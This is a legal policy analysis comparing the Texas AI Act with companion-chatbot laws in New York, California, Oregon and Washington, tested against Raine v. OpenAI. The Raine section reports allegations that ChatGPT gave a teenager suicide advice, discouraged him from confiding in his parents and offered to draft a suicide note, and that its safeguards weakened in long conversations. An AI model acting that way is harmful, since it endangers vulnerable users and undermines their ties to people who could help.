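|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must prove | The company intentionally aimed to incite or encourage self-harm, harm to others or crime | The company engaged in a false, misleading or deceptive practice; only some practices require intent | A covered service broke a specific duty, such as giving parents tools to control a child's privacy settings |
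| Penalty | $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, plus up to $40,000 a day | Up to $10,000 per violation | The DTPA's remedies apply |
| Notice before a lawsuit | 60 days, with a right to cure | Usually seven days, with no right to cure | The DTPA's rule applies |

Paxton's choice of the DTPA fits his past practice. Bracewell and Syed (2026) write in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* that he has expanded the reach of an already broad statute. On his reading, the state does not have to show that any consumer relied on a false claim or was harmed. In 2024 his office settled with Pieces Technology, a health care company that had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000 for its AI products. The state challenged the accuracy of that claim, so it did not need to show that the company wanted its software to make mistakes.

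The differences between the laws suggest why Texas left the Act out, though this is inference. In the petition, as quoted by Smalley, Texas blames OpenAI's "careless introduction of ChatGPT", but the incitement ban does not cover carelessness. The press release accuses the company of "knowing the dangers", but knowledge probably doesn't amount to intent either. Nelson's death and a Florida shooting that the petition also cites happened before the Act took effect, which would have been another obstacle. Under the Act, Texas would also have had to give OpenAI 60 days to cure. It could then have asked only for an order against further violations of the chapter, which is much narrower than outside review of every new model.

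The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also provided an existing case to follow. It had named OpenAI and Altman as defendants in June, and it too relied on consumer protection law. States can borrow from each other's work more easily in such cases than in one built on a new Texas statute.

The laws Texas chose also have limits. The DTPA mainly covers deception, so the state's case depends on what OpenAI told people, or failed to tell them, about safety and reliability. A company that sold a dangerous chatbot with frank warnings would be harder to sue. The failure-to-warn claim may also require the state to prove intent, because the DTPA's rule on withholding information applies when a seller meant to induce a purchase the buyer would otherwise have refused. That intent is still easier to prove than an intent to encourage suicide.

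The SCOPE count looks weaker. Courts have blocked parts of the law as unconstitutionally vague, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), although Paxton continues to sue under the rest. Most of the law's duties apply only to services where users interact with one another and post content that others can see. OpenAI can argue that users do neither in a private conversation with ChatGPT.

### The change of Attorney General

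In November 2026 Texans elected Nathan Johnson, a Democrat, to succeed Paxton as Attorney General in January. Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas* reported that Johnson and the new governor had both pledged more industry regulation and consumer protection. Johnson will take over the OpenAI lawsuit and have sole authority to enforce the Act.

During the campaign he told Axios that he would review the state's consumer protection, competition and employment laws within 30 days of taking office and send the legislature a list of changes to deal with AI. He said Texas's existing AI laws fell short because, for instance, they do not require employers to disclose when they use AI to decide whom to fire. He also accused Paxton of sparing companies linked to Musk and promised, "I'm not going to be selective in my enforcement."

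Johnson can change who gets investigated, but he would still have to prove what the bans require. Grok is an obvious test of his promise. His plan to ask for new legislation suggests that he sees more to gain from changing the law than from enforcing the current one harder, although he did not specifically criticize the intent standard.

### What the sandbox offers

The Act also creates a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can test AI systems while the state waives certain laws. The Department of Information Resources, the state's technology agency, runs it. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2025) requires applicants to describe the system and its intended use, assess its likely effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and explain how they would limit any harm during the test. Applicants must also prove that they comply with any applicable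 federal AI laws.

The department and any agency that would normally regulate the business have to approve the application. A participant can then test and deploy its system for up to 36 months, or longer if the department finds good cause. During that time, neither the Attorney General nor a state agency can punish the participant for breaking a law that the state has waived.

Section 553.051(e) excludes the bans from the sandbox's protection. A participant who intentionally uses a bot to encourage suicide, or who builds a system with intent to discriminate unlawfully, can face the same lawsuit as anyone else. The exclusion covers every prohibition and duty in the part of chapter 552 that contains the bans, so a clinic in the sandbox must still tell patients when it uses AI in their treatment.

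Sandbox participants mostly gain freedom from licensing. For example, a start-up might be able to test an AI financial adviser on real customers without the state registration it would otherwise need. That could save a small company a good deal of time and money, especially where the licensing rules were written for human professionals. But the Act does not list which laws the state can waive, so the value of joining depends on what each agency agrees to. The protection also covers only action by the state, so injured users can still sue.

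In return, participants report every quarter on the system's performance, their efforts to reduce its risks and user feedback. If a company reported that its chatbot was encouraging self-harm, it could hardly claim later that it had not known. The department must protect trade secrets and other sensitive information in the reports.

A regulator or the advisory Texas Artificial Intelligence Council can recommend removing a participant from the sandbox if its system poses an undue risk to the public or breaks a law that the state has not waived. The undue-risk ground does not depend on intent, so it is one of the few parts of the Act that let the state respond to an unintentionally dangerous system. But the sanction is only removal from a voluntary programme.

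The council has seven members. The governor appoints three, and the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House appoint two each. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Artificial Intelligence Council* gives the council many subjects to study, including laws that impede innovation, undue influence by technology companies and the use of AI to censor users. The council also trains government staff and recommends improvements to the sandbox.

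Neither the department nor the council had made much visible progress by the middle of 2026. In May, according to Chambers, the department had not yet publicised a standard way to apply to the sandbox. In August, appointments to the council were still pending. The delays may be connected, because the Act requires the department to consult the council when creating the sandbox. Senate Bill 1964, a separate 2025 law on the government's own use of AI, provides for a different sandbox for public agencies, so progress on that one would not mean private companies could apply to this one.

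## How companion-chatbot laws differ

The Act does not require chatbot companies to detect when a user is suicidal. New York and California passed laws in 2025 that do, and a company can violate either law without intending harm. These laws apply to companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that sustain a human-like social or emotional relationship with the user, although each statute defines the term differently.

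### The New York and California duties

New York's law, article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect on 5 November 2025. Its main rule, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1701* (2025), prohibits providing an AI companion without a protocol for taking "reasonable efforts" to detect and address users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. At a minimum, the chatbot must refer such users to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. The operator must also tell users they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours after that, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1703*, the Attorney General can seek a court order and fines of up to $15,000 a day. Users cannot sue under the law, and the fines go to a suicide prevention fund,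 according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

California's law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators to do more than refer users to a hotline. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires them to maintain a protocol "for preventing the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". Operators must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, tell the state each year how many crisis referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

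Under both laws, an operator may comply even if its protocol fails in use. California requires operators to "maintain" a protocol, and a single harmful reply does not show that they have stopped maintaining it. A plaintiff would have to argue that a protocol that keeps failing is not one "for preventing" harmful replies.

California's and New York's laws differ more in their definitions than in the duties they impose. California covers any system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", whatever the company built it for, unless it is used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) covers only systems "designed to simulate" a sustained human-like relationship by doing three things: remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions and keeping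 up a dialogue on personal matters. It exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. A company's purpose therefore matters in New York, but only for deciding whether the law applies to its product.

### What states added in 2026

Oregon borrowed New York's three-part definition and California's right to sue. Its main addition, in the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), is that the chatbot's protocol must use clinical best practices to determine how the chatbot intervenes further when users keep talking about suicide after it has given them a hotline number. The Attorney General has no role in enforcing the law, according to Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*.

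Washington's governor signed a similar law on 24 March 2026, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. Like California's law, it defines companion chatbots broadly. The House's version, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), required operators to "implement" their protocol as well as maintain it, which makes a protocol that exists only in writing harder to defend. It also barred operators from letting chatbots use certain techniques to keep minors talking, such as feigning loneliness when a child tries to leave. Injured users can sue, but the law does not set fixed minimum damages as Oregon's and California's do, according to LexBlog.

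California returned to the subject in September with Senate Bill 1119, or "Adam's Law". Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier. That bill would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, among other things, according to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064* (2025). The new law lets children use such chatbots but requires operators to assess the risks before release and take reasonable steps to reduce them. OpenAI supported the law, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

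The California bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. The Texas incitement ban, by contrast, requires intent for any violation.

The same bill seems to leave a gap in protections for children. It deletes Senate Bill 243's rules for users known to be minors, effective 1 January 2027 under California's usual timetable, but most of the new protections start six months later. The general suicide protocol stays in force throughout.

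New York went furthest, with a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026. It adds article 48 to the General Business Law and bans twelve "unsafe" features in chatbots that minors use. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) does not require a chatbot to simulate a relationship, and it covers almost any generative AI system that holds a continuing conversation. The banned features include outputs that endorse or facilitate suicide, flatter the user or encourage secrecy. Operators can offer these features only to users they have established are adults through an approved age check.

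| Law | Chatbots covered | Crisis protocol | Reminders that it is a machine | Rules for minors | Reporting | Who can sue, and for what | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Act | Any AI system | None | Only from government agencies and health care providers | Bans on some sexual uses of AI involving children | None | Attorney General, after 60 days to cure; $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, plus up to $40,000 a day | 1 January 2026 |
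| New York, article 47 | Designed to simulate a relationship in three listed ways | Detect and refer | At the start and every three hours | None | None | Attorney General; up to $15,000 a day | 5 November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | Capable of meeting social needs | Prevent self-harm content and refer | If a reasonable person would be misled | Until 2027, for known minors: disclosure, three-hourly break reminders, limits on sexual content | Yearly to the state from July 2027 | Injured people; actual damages or $1,000 per violation | 1 January 2026 |
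| Oregon, SB 1546 | Close to New York's article 47 | Detect, refer, prevent encouragement, intervene again if needed | If a reasonable person would be misled | Three-hourly reminders; limits on romance, guilt and reward schedules | Yearly, in public | Injured people; actual damages or $1,000 per violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Washington, HB 2225 (House version) | Able to sustain a relationship | Detect, refer, prevent encouragement | At the start and every three hours | Hourly reminders; limits on sexual content and manipulative techniques | Public count of referrals | Injured people and the state, under consumer protection law | 1 January 2027 |
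| California, SB 1119 | As SB 243, for users under 18 | Refer; in an imminent crisis, alert a parent or connect the child to a helpline | Periodic | Default limits of one hour a session and two a day; 14 behaviours to prevent | Independent audits, the first due by 2029 for existing chatbots | Public prosecutors, up to $15,000 per child per violation; harmed children, actual damages | Mostly 1 July 2027 |
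| New York, article 48 | Almost any conversational AI | None, but bans outputs that promote suicide | None at set times | Twelve banned features | None | Attorney General; up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages | 1 January 2027 |

### *Raine v. OpenAI* under each law

Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT gave him advice about suicide, discouraged him from turning to his parents and offered to draft a suicide note. According to their complaint, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content but never ended a conversation. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. None of the laws in the table was in force when he died, so the case can only serve as an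 example of how their wording might apply.

In Texas the family could not sue under the Act. ChatGPT is clearly an AI system, but the Attorney General would have to prove that OpenAI aimed to encourage suicide or self-harm. The flagged messages are evidence of what the company's systems detected, and perhaps of what its staff knew, but that is probably not enough to prove such an aim. The parents later amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards to keep users engaged. That would help the state more, but the allegation is still that OpenAI wanted longer conversations and accepted the danger, not that it aimed to encourage self-harm.

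ChatGPT probably counts as a companion chatbot under Senate Bill 243 because it can sustain a relationship across conversations and people don't use it only for work. CalMatters (2025) also read the law as covering it. The parents would then have to show that OpenAI lacked the required protocol and that they suffered an injury as a result. OpenAI would point to its 100 referrals. The parents could reply that the law requires a protocol for preventing self-harm content, and that an offer to draft a suicide note is such content. Causation would be harder to prove, since they would need to link the death to the missing protocol and not just to ChatGPT.

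Adam's Law fits the allegations more closely. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to self-harm or discouraging the child from telling an appropriate adult about a safety concern. The family would have to prove that OpenAI's measures were unreasonable and that this caused actual harm. The rule on imminent crises applies only if the operator "determines" that a threat is credible and imminent, so an operator that doesn't determine this has no duty to act under the rule. If it does, it can either alert a parent or give the child direct access to a helpline, although Lecher describes the alert as compulsory.

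If Raine had lived in New York, article 47 might not have applied. OpenAI could argue that it designed and marketed ChatGPT mainly as an assistant, and the state would have to show that ChatGPT asked unprompted emotional questions. If the article did apply, the state would need to prove only that the protocol was missing or inadequate, but a chatbot that had offered a hotline 100 times might comply. Article 48 removes most of these difficulties. It covers ChatGPT, and the state would have to show that a feature of the chatbot produced the banned outputs and that OpenAI had not properly established that Raine was an adult. The state would not have to prove intent or that the outputs caused his death.

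The European Union's ban on manipulative AI falls between the Texas Act and these duties. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans manipulative techniques for their harmful effects as well as their aims, like the manipulation clause in House Bill 1709. According to the preamble, the provider need not have intended the harm. A regulator applying article 5 to *Raine* could therefore rely on what the conversations did to him, but would still have to identify a manipulative or deceptive technique, and simply agreeing with him might not count as one.

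### Objections to the duties

Broad definitions cover products that few people would call companions. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* argues that California's wording could include a bank's financial wellness bot or an online "study buddy". IAPP's *A view from DC* makes a similar point about chatbots that build brand loyalty. This seems tolerable for a suicide protocol, since a student might well confide in a study buddy and a mistaken referral to a hotline does little harm. The narrower definitions in Oregon's law and New York's article 47 have a worse flaw, since both might miss the general-purpose assistant at the centre of the best-known case.

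The free-speech objection is much stronger against article 48 than against the protocols. Courts generally give states more room to require factual notices from businesses than to ban speech by its content. Article 48 bans flattery and outputs presented as the chatbot's "personal opinions". A tutoring bot that told a 12-year-old "I think this is a brilliant essay" might break both rules. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, who said the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". New York's Attorney General can issue rules to clarify the terms. But a law meant to protect children can still be unconstitutional. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent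 video games to minors. California's protocol also carries some legal risk, since "suicide content" could include a discussion of *Romeo and Juliet* or a conversation with someone whose brother has killed himself.

Privacy is harder to reconcile with the duties, because a company cannot detect suicidal users without scanning what everyone writes. Age checks collect more data, and Adam's Law makes companies keep certain records of children's conversations about self-harm for at least three years. Legislatures have set some sensible limits, though these don't remove the need for scanning. New York requires companies to delete age-check data immediately, with limited exceptions, and to offer a method that avoids government identification or preserves anonymity. California bars personal information from the yearly reports and doesn't require companies to alert a parent where that might endanger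 the child.

Small developers' costs differ by law. Adam's Law exempts companies with under $500 million in yearly revenue from audits until 2032, but not from risk assessments. In Oregon the greater danger is litigation, because the law does not define what counts as one violation. If each message counted as one, a single user's claim could reach tens of thousands of dollars and a class action tens of millions, according to an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, reported by PYMNTS. Legislators could keep the protocols and reduce this risk by capping damages per user.

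The hardest objection to answer is that the protocols may not work. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. ChatGPT might first offer a hotline, then many messages later give an answer that broke its own rules. The Raines allege something similar. This suggests that laws that require only a referral address the easier part of the problem, and that Oregon was right to require further intervention. The safeguards can be improved, though. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated model behaved as intended in 91% of a set of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for its predecessor. OpenAI ran these tests against its own standards, and they measured the model's replies rather than whether anyone was safer.

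The laws require companies to report how many crisis-line referrals they make. A high count could mean that many users are distressed or that the detector is oversensitive, and it doesn't show whether anyone called. California's audits should be more useful because auditors must document how companies tested their safeguards. But the full audit reports go to the Attorney General only on request and stay confidential, so the public will see only summaries.

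### What could change the comparison

President Donald Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 to discourage state AI laws. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, on grounds including free speech and interstate commerce, and threatened to withhold federal funds from states with onerous rules, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws RAISE the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. The order cannot repeal state laws by itself, but it also called for a federal law to override them, with an exception for child safety. That exception applies to the proposed legislation, not to the task force's lawsuits. It would best fit Adam's Law and article 48, which protect minors. The protocols in article 47, Senate Bill 243 and the Oregon law protect adults too, so Congress could keep the rules for children and override the rest.

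The Texas Legislature meets again in January 2027 and could draw on several other states' approaches. PYMNTS reported that Baker Botts was tracking 78 chatbot bills in 27 states in 2026, and Gluck told Levy that other states could copy California or New York when their legislatures reconvene. Texas could add a crisis protocol requirement without changing the Act's bans or its intent standard. Lawmakers would have to decide whether families could enforce it, a right they refused to include in the Act in 2025.
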